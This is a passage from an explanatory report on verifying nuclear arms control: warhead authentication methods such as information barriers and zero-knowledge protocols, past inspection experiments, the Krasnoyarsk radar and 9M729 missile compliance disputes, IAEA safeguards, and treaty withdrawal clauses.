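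Wan and colleagues also find that agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. They attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow each had the motive and power to demand close inspection of the other. The Iran deal fits this explanation poorly, because it placed fourth even though its inspections applied only to Iran.

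The scores measure what an agreement provides for, which can differ from what inspectors manage to do. New START would have earned the same score in 2019, when both sides used their full inspection quotas, and in 2022, when no inspector had visited a missile base for two years.

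## Checking warheads without revealing their design

New START inspectors counted covered objects on missiles, but nobody had to show that any of them was a warhead. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that no state has yet tried to confirm under an arms control agreement that another state has dismantled its nuclear weapons. No treaty has counted stored warheads, either.

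This is partly because negotiators mainly wanted to prevent a surprise attack, and a warhead in a storage bunker cannot be used in one. Mayhew and colleagues add that warheads are much smaller than missiles, so satellites are less useful and inspectors would need to get closer.

The radiation that identifies a warhead can also reveal its design. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons, which detectors can pick up from a few metres away. The rest of the weapon changes this radiation as it passes through, so an expert can use a detailed reading to learn something about how the weapon is built, which the owner wants to keep from rivals. The non-proliferation treaty also forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire weapons, so they cannot simply show a warhead to international inspectors.

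In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, no deal was possible when each percentage point of extra detection gave the inspecting side military information worth 0.6. If better equipment cut that to 0.2, inspections could safely add 60 points of detection instead of 20, and a deal would become possible.

### Thresholds and templates

An attribute check tests whether an object has agreed properties, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template check compares the object's radiation measurements with those of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

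| | Attribute check | Template check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the object meet agreed thresholds? | Does the object match a trusted reference? |
| What it requires | Thresholds that the owner is willing to disclose | A genuine warhead of each type, kept under guard |
| What could wrongly pass | Nuclear material that was never in a warhead | Copies of a fake reference |
| What could wrongly fail | A real warhead that falls outside the thresholds | A real warhead of another type, or one placed differently |

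An attribute check is easier to fool if its thresholds are loose, but tighter thresholds reveal more about the weapon. A template check avoids this tradeoff, but it works only if the reference warhead is real. Inspectors could take the reference from a deployed missile chosen at random. To defeat this, a government would have to put fake warheads on many of the missiles it relies on for deterrence.

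### Who can trust the box?

For either method, inspectors could use an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement but displays only "yes" or "no". The host must make sure that the device does not store or transmit anything else (certification), and the inspectors must make sure that the host has not rigged it to show "yes" for a fake (authentication).

These needs conflict. Whoever builds the device could tamper with it, and once it has measured a secret object, the host will not want inspectors to take it home and open it. Modern electronics make tampering harder to detect, because a chip can contain millions of parts too small to check with X-rays.

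As a partial remedy, the inspectors can supply several identical devices and let the host take apart all but two. If the inspectors had rigged two out of ten, the chance that both would be left intact is 2/(10 × 9), or about 2%. A single rigged device would have a 20% chance of being left intact, but the inspectors could not be sure that the host would use it.

### The Black Sea experiment, 1989

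The first public test on a real warhead had no information barrier. On 5 July 1989, during a START dispute over sea-launched cruise missiles, the Soviet government let American scientists measure a warhead on the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) reports that neither the Soviet nor the US government had knowingly let outsiders so close to a warhead with such a precise detector before.

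The Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up the seismic stations near the Soviet test site, organised the American team. Its detector, placed on the launch tube, identified both uranium and plutonium. A Soviet helicopter with neutron detectors detected the warhead from up to 76 metres away. However, the launch tube was unshielded and above deck, and two other Soviet detectors missed the warhead. In a later paper also called *The Black Sea Experiment*, Cochran (2011) concedes that a shielded warhead, or one stored near a ship's reactor, would be extremely hard to find.

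Cochran, who organised the American team, also recalls that a KGB officer stood over the scientists to enforce a ten-minute limit. By adding time for setup and calibration, they collected about 24 minutes of data. They concluded that measurements this brief would not reveal sensitive design information, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Scientists at the American weapons laboratory Livermore later compared the data with a library of American designs and drew conclusions about the type of warhead. Cochran thinks this did no harm to Soviet security. Still, the episode shows that a host cannot judge a leak by what the visiting inspectors can work out, because specialists in the inspectors' own country may know much more.

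In December 1989, General Colin Powell, the top American military officer, told Cochran that the lack of effective verification was one reason not to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships. Less than two years later, President Bush announced that the United States would remove them without any verification.

### The Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had plutonium and uranium that they no longer needed for weapons. From 1996 they worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on a way for its inspectors to monitor this material permanently, even while its form was still classified.

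Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered proving that each item was a warhead or part of one, but decided against it, partly because authenticating a template would be difficult. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes what inspectors would check instead: whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed amount. A prototype flashed a green light for yes and a red one for no, and shut down if anyone opened it.

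To decide how many containers to check, the parties assumed that secretly taking back about 1% of the monitored material could matter strategically. If a country had emptied 10 of 1,000 containers, inspectors would have to check about 205 at random to have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one.

Authentication was still a problem. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, the host would examine it using secret methods and might reject it without explanation or never return it. The parties therefore agreed to design, build and test the equipment together.

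Their working group reported in 2002 that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent IAEA verification. Shea blames the project's end on the new Bush and Putin administrations, which gave it less support than their predecessors had. Mayhew agrees that the parties lost the political will to continue, but notes that they had not settled authentication, costs or the conditions for permanently removing material from weapons use. The finding also covered an easier task than verifying dismantlement. The method worked only for plutonium, and a green light did not mean that the object had ever been a warhead. American and Russian laboratories continued testing the prototype until 2010, but the IAEA would have needed to authenticate it separately before using it.

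### Exercises with mock bombs

In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that warheads were being dismantled. For an exercise in June 2009 they swapped roles to avoid spreading real secrets. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and British experts played the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.

The inspectors mixed glitter into the glue on their seals and photographed the random patterns, so nobody could replace a seal unnoticed. Their information barrier showed the expected result at each of four measurements. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that the inspectors were highly confident they had followed the same object from start to finish. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and at times there were too few hosts to supervise all the inspectors.

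More seriously, none of the checks could prove that the object was the bomb Torland had declared. If Torland had sealed a fake in the container at the start, the inspectors would have tracked the fake without knowing it. The two governments call this the "initialisation problem".

In December 2010 the two countries held another exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with British hosts who had orders to put security first. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and could not learn how the containers were made. They never worked out a suitable inspection plan, and they left unsure what the building was for and worried that the host could fake a measurement. As in Iraq, the host's secrecy made inspectors suspicious even though the host was honest.

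The British-Norwegian barrier later measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and in standard samples in 2014, but its makers still called it a research tool.

Since 2014 more than 25 countries have joined the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV). In 2019 about 30 experts took part in an exercise measuring plutonium at Mol, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry. In April 2022 delegates from 12 countries practised inspecting a mock weapon at Jülich in Germany, with barium and californium in place of plutonium (University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022)). After an earlier walkthrough of a dismantlement, the IPNDV concluded that existing ideas should make multinational monitoring possible, though "tough challenges remain". The British-Norwegian and Jülich exercises support that conclusion for tracking an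 object once it is under monitoring. They are weaker evidence that inspectors could detect a fake warhead, since no real warhead was available for comparison.

### Comparing without measuring

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording a warhead's secret design in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with the example of Alice, who wants to show Bob that two cups hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number.

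Suppose each cup holds 30 marbles. Out of Bob's sight, Alice puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both. He finds 100 in each, the total they agreed on beforehand, so he learns only that the cups matched.

Now suppose the second cup holds only 20, and Alice tries to hide this by putting 80 marbles in one bucket.

| Bob's choice | First cup (30 marbles) | Second cup (20 marbles) | Result |
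|---|---|---|---|
| The pairing Alice hoped for | 30 + 70 = 100 | 20 + 80 = 100 | Alice escapes |
| The other pairing | 30 + 80 = 110 | 20 + 70 = 90 | Bob catches her |

Alice has a 50% chance of cheating undetected once, but only about a 3% chance of doing so five times in a row. Bob also learns something about the cups from the wrong totals, so cheating puts her secret at risk.

To check a warhead, inspectors would compare it with a reference warhead, using a separate set of neutron detectors for each. The host would first secretly preload each detector with the number of counts needed to bring a genuine warhead's reading up to the agreed total. Inspectors would then choose which set to use with which object and send neutrons through both objects into the detectors. If the two objects matched, every detector would show roughly the agreed total, as if no object had been there.

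Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested this on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors were vials in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The researchers could confirm that a pattern matched without learning what it was, and could detect patterns that differed significantly.

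They also calculated the odds for a host who presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference. The host prepares nine sets of detectors to suit the fakes and one to suit the reference. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspectors happen to use the right set with the reference. Otherwise, if the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's overall chance of escaping is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%

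Repeating the test lowers this. But the method still needs a genuine reference, so it protects the secret without solving the initialisation problem.

### Simpler electronics

Another approach hides the object's properties with a foil whose composition only the host knows. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) assumes that the neutron signal depends only on the combined thickness of the object and the foil, so an inspector who sees the total cannot tell how much of it comes from the object.

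In May 2026 Kowitt and colleagues added an information barrier with no digital parts. It has about 500 components, each large enough to test individually, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The device counts neutrons in two agreed energy ranges and discards the rest. The researchers tested it with highly enriched uranium behind a foil as the genuine item and depleted uranium as the fake. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the genuine item and 0.482 for the fake. The difference was six times the measurement uncertainty, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

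This is progress on authentication, but the test was easy in other ways. The objects were simple plates with very different enrichment levels, and the researchers did not try a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They left out some data because the neutron source was unstable, and they did not work out how to authenticate the source, the detector or the cables. Outside the United States, researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a related zero-knowledge scheme in 2025.

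### Warheads missing from the list

Even a perfect warhead check, like a missile inspection, covers only what a government declares. Verification specialists distinguish between a declaration's correctness (the declared items are what the government says they are) and its completeness (nothing is left out).

Suppose a country declares 1,000 warheads and hides 50. The hidden warheads add 5% to its force. If both sides then cut to 100 declared warheads, the cheater has 150 and its rival has 100.

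Better record-keeping can make a false list of warheads harder to maintain, because each movement has to fit the earlier record. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes that states exchange coded entries for individual warheads, update them several times a day and prove mathematically that the entries comply with the treaty's limits. A state could reveal particular entries later but could not secretly change them. Mayhew and colleagues describe other proposals that would use seals and sensors to track declared warheads between sites, without measuring the warheads themselves. Even with these systems, a government could leave some warheads off the list from the start.

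South Africa offers the best precedent for checking that a country's declaration is complete. After it gave up its small arsenal, it let the IAEA visit any place at any time and reconstruct the programme's history. A country that plans to keep part of its arsenal has much more to hide, and searching for undeclared sites raises other problems.

### The UN expert group

These questions will go to a new United Nations Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which Brazil and Norway proposed. The vote on the resolution was 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The group will have 21 members and hold four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029.

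The members will seek consensus, but they will serve in a personal capacity and their work will not bind their governments in later negotiations. This may let them discuss solutions that no government is ready to endorse. However, only a nuclear-armed state can provide a real warhead for testing those solutions.

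## Finding and answering violations

Inspectors and satellites can find something that seems to violate a treaty, but governments still have to decide whether it does and how to respond. Analysts first rule out innocent explanations. Diplomats then raise the matter privately and ask for access. If that fails, the government accuses its rival in public. The rival may correct the violation, or the accuser may retaliate or leave the treaty. Two disputes went through nearly all of these steps. One concerned a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which Moscow eventually tore down. The other concerned Russia's 9M729 missile and ended with the collapse of the INF Treaty.

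### The commissions

The SALT agreements of 1972 relied on a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance in private. The INF Treaty set up a similar body, the Special Verification Commission. Neither could issue a ruling, because both sides had to agree to any result.

The older commission was useful when rules were unclear. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most early American complaints about the treaty on missile defences fell into "gray" areas, and the two governments settled them by agreeing on what terms such as "testing in ABM mode" meant. In 1979 the Carter administration told the Senate that, for every activity the United States had raised in the commission, either the Soviets had stopped it or later information had removed the concern.

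Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under President Reagan, argued that Carter's officials had settled these disputes by accepting the violations. He thought the commission could deal with ambiguities, but said "the problem is violations" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*). Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that public charges of cheating made useful discussion there harder. A private forum lets a government stop a violation without admitting to it, but outsiders then can't tell whether the accuser prevailed or gave in.

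### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1990

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. Work had begun several years earlier, but clouds and long Arctic nights had delayed its discovery. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's border, facing outward, because a radar further inland could also guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

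The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviets to stop building the radar while the two sides discussed it. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis replied that its position and angle would prevent it from tracking the launch or landing of Soviet crewed spacecraft. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) reported this exchange from a leaked American document. The administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985.

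In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress and their advisers spend four hours at the radar site. They took about 1,000 photographs and found a shoddy, unfinished building with no protection against a nuclear blast. They concluded that it did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). The State Department disagreed, and its legal case was stronger, because the treaty restricted where such a radar stood and which way it faced, and satellites had already shown both. The visit was more useful as evidence of the radar's purpose, since a radar meant to direct a missile defence during a nuclear war would need protection.

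Soviet officials already knew that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty. One of them, Vitaly Katayev, conceded this in an internal note of December 1986, which George Washington University has published. In November 1987 senior Soviet officials still recommended bargaining. In *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, also published by the university, they said the treaty also banned new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, and they suggested mothballing all three sites. As a last resort, they proposed removing the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years.

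Washington said the radars at Thule and Fylingdales were upgrades of old ones and refused to trade. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* records that U.S. negotiators had orders to seek the demolition of both Krasnoyarsk buildings and the destruction of their foundations with explosives. In August 1988 the U.S. government announced in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* that there could be no START agreement while the radar stood. It also threatened to declare a material breach, which would have allowed the United States to suspend or end the ABM Treaty. Most of the main agencies had wanted that declaration in July, but Reagan held back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Suggest U.S. Role at Key Radar Station*.

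Moscow first offered to turn the site into a civilian space research centre, but in September 1989 Gorbachev promised to dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. Demolition had begun by May 1990.

Shevardnadze explained the delay by saying that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, and he implied that the military had misled it (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989)). That can only be part of the explanation, because his name is on the November 1987 bargaining paper, written almost a year after Katayev's note.

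The United States correctly identified the Krasnoyarsk radar as a violation but probably misjudged why the Soviets built it. American officials feared that it would direct a nationwide missile defence. Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) relies on two former Soviet experts who said that it was for early warning. The legal site, in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure, so the defence ministry built inland to save money.

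### The 9M729 missile, 2008–2019

The INF Treaty's ban on land-based missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres. It did not cover missiles for ships and aircraft, which the parties could test from a fixed launcher on land. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this exception to fly the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Together, the tests let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range, although each test looked legal on its own.

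American officials took years to rule out error before accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty. They saw cruise missile tests in 2008 but could not tell at first that the missile was meant to be launched from land. By late 2011 they were briefing Congress about a possible violation. They raised it with Russia in May 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes it as more likely that analysts needed data from many tests.

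Russia denied everything and asked for more evidence. Coats saw this as an attempt to find out how the Americans had detected the missile. Detailed evidence may persuade other governments, but it also shows the violator what to hide next time. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of tests and the names of the companies involved, but did not publish the missile's Russian name until November 2017. Russia admitted that the missile existed only after the name was published.

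Russia next said that the missile's longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres. Even if true, this was a weak defence, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out. For example, a missile that burned a quarter of a kilogram of fuel per kilometre would fly 480 kilometres on 120 kilograms, but if its tank could hold 500 kilograms, its range under the treaty would be 2,000 kilometres.

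The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 for the first time in 13 years (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*). Russia deployed the disputed 9M729 missile the following month, and a second meeting in December 2017 also failed to resolve the dispute. Russia accused the United States of violations too, claiming that its target rockets for missile defence tests were banned missiles, that its armed drones were banned cruise missiles, and that its missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 if the United States showed that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused because looking at a parked missile would not reveal its range, and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment. The United States left the treaty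 that August.

Mayhew and colleagues partly blame the collapse on the two governments for not making full use of the commission, and advise raising concerns early and privately. But the Americans spent more than a year on private talks before going public, and Russia would not even admit that the missile existed. An earlier commission meeting might have helped with the Romanian launchers, since the question about them was fair and an inspection could have settled it. It seems less likely to have changed Russia's position on the 9M729.

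### Why Moscow gave up the radar but kept the missile

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could see | Location and direction, from a satellite photograph | Flight tests, which analysts had to link together |
| Raised privately | 1983 | 2013 |
| Value to Moscow | An unfinished radar | A deployed missile that the military wanted |
| What Washington withheld | START, which Gorbachev wanted | Little that Russia wanted as much |
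| Proof of repair | Demolition, visible to satellites | Destruction of every missile and launcher |
| Leaders in office | Had inherited the project | Had probably started it |

The most important difference was probably what each government wanted. Gorbachev wanted cuts in long-range weapons and could get them by giving up a radar he had not ordered. By contrast, Russian leaders had disliked the INF Treaty for years. In 2007 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so it could counter missiles in Iran, Pakistan and China. American economic penalties and research on a matching missile did not outweigh that interest. Krepon suspects the Russian military wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded in 1987, though he calls this speculative.

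American aims had changed too. President George H. W. Bush wanted START, while President Trump gave China's absence from the INF Treaty as a second reason for leaving it. Clearer evidence made the Krasnoyarsk dispute easier to settle but was not enough by itself, since Moscow denied the violation for six years after the first photograph.

### What Iraq hid from inspectors

In both disputes, the United States found the suspect object itself. Inspectors applying safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have a harder task, because they must look for secret nuclear plants in countries that also have legal ones.

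From the early 1970s, countries without nuclear weapons had to declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors measured the material, checked the accounts, and used seals and cameras to detect any removal. In practice, these inspections tested whether declarations were correct but did little to test whether they were complete, so a country could still hide a second plant.

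The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but states generally thought it should do so only when there was already credible evidence of a violation. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) collects experts' explanations for this gap. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought few countries could build them, and doubted that governments would accept wider searches. The IAEA also lacked good methods for finding such plants.

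Iraq showed how badly inspections could fail. It worked on a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and the world learned how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq also planned to take uranium from a reactor that the IAEA was monitoring, but abandoned the plan after bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the IAEA, compared Iraq's significance for safeguards to Chernobyl's for nuclear safety.

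### The Additional Protocol of 1997

The IAEA began by using powers it had neglected, such as taking dust samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each country may accept on top of its existing agreement.

| | Before 1991 | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What a country declares | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Also uranium mines, centrifuge factories, research without nuclear material, and other buildings at nuclear sites |
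| Visits to other places | Special inspections, which were rare | Usually 24 hours' notice for newly declared places; sampling elsewhere, with some exceptions |
| What the IAEA can conclude | Declared material remains in peaceful use | Also, after a long review, that it has found no sign of undeclared activity |

The extra declarations make it harder to keep a false story consistent. A country that hides an enrichment plant must now also hide the factory that makes its centrifuges and explain where any missing uranium went. But the IAEA's review can take years. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries with a Protocol in force, so it could not yet say that those 60 had no undeclared activities.

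Inspectors also still depend on tips. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear plants. It began investigating in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because of information from intelligence agencies, while in Iraq it had special powers from the UN Security Council. Intelligence agencies are better than inspectors at finding suspicious sites, but other governments may not believe them, so an international inspection can make an accusation more credible. In Syria, the tip came only after Israel had bombed the suspected site in 2007. The IAEA later concluded that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor.

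### Reconstructing the past in South Africa and Iran

South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the NPT in 1991 and revealed them in 1993. Inspectors were given free access and compared past production with what remained to check that it had not kept any material. This method has limits even when the host helps. Suppose inspectors estimate from records that a plant made 1,000 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, give or take 3%. A government could hide 30 kilograms, possibly enough for a bomb, without creating a clear discrepancy. Inspectors therefore also need interviews, documents and visits. South Africa had good reason to provide them because it had chosen to disarm.

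Iran is much less cooperative. While Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, the IAEA took samples at three undeclared sites and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In November 2025 the agency reported that it still could not verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Even if inspectors regain access, they will still have to reconstruct what happened to the uranium while they were away.

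### Does a clean record show that verification works?

Baker, who studied this history for its lessons about AI, finds that the strongest widely used verification system of each type has had no known major failure. The three systems are IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections and data exchanges of INF, START I and New START, and the sensor network of the comprehensive test ban. Under weaker safeguards without the Protocol, inspectors missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

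The finding holds up, but it rests on very few attempts to cheat. The 9M729 missile is the only serious secret violation either side has alleged under the three missile treaties. INF inspections ended in May 2001, so satellites and other intelligence found the missile without them. Baker says about five years passed between the start of development and the accusation, but that is roughly the time between the first flight tests and the accusation. Coats dates the start of development to the mid-2000s, which makes the delay closer to eight years.

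Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapon while applying the Additional Protocol, and Baker notes that it is unclear how long its undeclared work went on before inspectors found traces of it. The test-ban network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, but North Korea wasn't trying to hide them. The alleged Chinese test of 2020 would be a better trial of the network, but no one has been able to establish that it happened.

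Successful cheating also stays out of the record unless someone reveals it later. The table shows how likely a verification system is to have no known failures after governments attempt four secret violations, depending on how many attempts it catches and how often the missed ones are later revealed.

| Share of attempts the system catches | If 20% of missed attempts come to light | If 80% come to light |
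|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 13% |
| 90% | 92% | 72% |

A clean record is much better evidence that a verification system works when most of the cheating it misses comes out some other way, because if that cheating usually stays secret, even a poor system will probably look perfect.

Baker gives reasons to think nuclear secrets come out. A government that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige normally wants others to know, and new leaders sometimes expose their predecessors' programmes. The known failures of the older safeguards support this. But Israel and South Africa kept quiet about their weapons for years, and a country that already has thousands of warheads would gain little prestige from announcing 50 hidden ones. So the clean record is better evidence that no new country has secretly built a bomb under the Protocol than that Russia and the United States have declared every missile.

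### Who decides, and how much a violation matters

Under a treaty between two rivals, each government judges the other. In Washington, intelligence agencies assess the evidence, but policy officials decide whether it amounts to a violation. Congress has also tried to influence the decision. In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution calling the Krasnoyarsk radar a clear violation, according to The American Presidency Project. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have released the United States from the INF Treaty's ban if the president found that Russia had the banned missile. The final law left out that provision.

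The IAEA is more independent, but governments sit on its board. The board can report a country to the UN Security Council without proving every suspicion, and any of the five permanent members can then veto action.

Neither the Krasnoyarsk radar nor the 9M729 missile was clearly a militarily significant violation, because Washington had time to respond to both. The radar was at least four years from operation when the Americans found it, and in 1985 Kenneth Adelman, head of the US arms control agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. The United States had about five years' warning before Russia deployed the missile. Long-range missiles could already hit the same cities as the 9M729, and Jim Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

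Coats was more worried, because the new missiles were fairly cheap, hard to destroy and accurate enough to threaten European ports and bases with conventional warheads. Mattis also thought that tolerating the violation could undermine other arms control agreements. Reagan had argued similarly in 1987 that no treaty violation could be minor. Even so, he signed the INF Treaty that December with the radar still standing, and made its removal a condition of the next agreement.

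## Planning for withdrawal, suspension and expiry

Nearly every arms control treaty explains how to leave it, so a government that no longer wants one seldom has to break it. These clauses usually get little attention when governments sign, but they determined how much warning the other members got when governments left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. New START instead ran to its last permitted day, but by then most of its checks had stopped.

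### The exit clauses

The ABM Treaty was of "unlimited duration", but either party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". *International Agreements of Unlimited Duration* (Christol 2002) notes that the departing party had to describe those events in its notice of withdrawal. No court or commission judged the explanation, so in practice the clause required a delay and a public explanation.

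| Treaty | Term | Notice for withdrawal | Must the party give a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then unlimited from 1995 | Three months | Yes |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Unlimited | Six months | Yes |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Unlimited | Six months | No |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | To the end of 2012 | Three months | No |
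| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | Three months | Yes |

The Moscow Treaty's clause, which Outlook India printed in full, is the loosest in the table. A notice period is useful only if it is long compared with the time a rival needs to exploit its freedom from the treaty's limits. Six months is adequate warning of a missile defence that takes years to build, but poor warning of loading stored warheads onto bombers, which takes days or weeks.

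North Korea showed how a government can use up its notice period in advance. It announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and declared that only one day of the notice period remained.

A fixed term also weakens each side's reason to comply. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side keeps the agreement because cheating would end future cooperation. If both know that the agreement will end after year ten, neither has any future cooperation to lose by building in year ten. If both will build in year ten anyway, neither has any to lose by building in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

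The prospect of renewal can prevent this. Let *q* be the chance each year that the agreement survives into the next, and suppose both sides build from then on if it does not. With the payoffs used earlier, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

*w* × *q* ≥ 1/2

where *w* is the weight a side puts on next year's payoff. A side with *w* = 0.8 will therefore keep the agreement only if it sees at least a 62.5% chance of survival. In a stag hunt, an end date does much less harm, because neither side gains by building while it expects the other to hold back.

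### The ABM Treaty and START II

President George W. Bush gave notice of US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to the Federation of American Scientists. He cited efforts by other states and by terrorists to acquire missiles and weapons of mass destruction as the extraordinary events justifying withdrawal. He did not accuse Russia of a violation. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

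The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty ended START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, the weapons that had worried Kissinger. The US Senate had approved START II in 1996. The Russian parliament approved it in 2000, but made Russia's participation depend on the ABM Treaty remaining in force. On 14 June 2002, one day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

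This did limited damage to arms control. START II had been stuck for years, partly because the Senate never approved the related agreements that Russia's parliament had demanded, and Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty, with lower warhead limits, three weeks earlier. But the Moscow Treaty did not restrict MIRVs, so Russia kept its large multi-warhead missiles and later deployed new ones. In 2018 Putin presented several new long-range weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

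### INF and Open Skies

In February 2019 the United States said that Russia's 9M729 missile had broken the INF Treaty. On those grounds it gave notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its obligations, and Russia suspended its own in response. The treaty therefore stopped operating six months before it legally ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

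The Open Skies Treaty, loosely based on Eisenhower's 1955 proposal, allowed 34 countries to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another. The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left in November. It complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States lost little information by leaving because its satellites could capture most of what the flights photographed, but several of its allies had no such satellites.

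Russia then asked the remaining members to promise that they would not pass images of its territory to Washington. It was not satisfied with their answers and left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. As with START II, one government's exit removed much of the other's reason to stay. The treaty still applies to the other 32 countries, but no longer covers the two whose forces concerned them most.

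### New START, 2020–2026

The United States and Russia had met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline, and they paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. That October, four months before the treaty was due to expire, Russia offered to extend it for a year and freeze all warheads, including stored ones. The first Trump administration wanted the freeze verified, and the two sides ran out of time. President Biden took office in January 2021 and agreed to the full five-year extension on 3 February, two days before the expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022).

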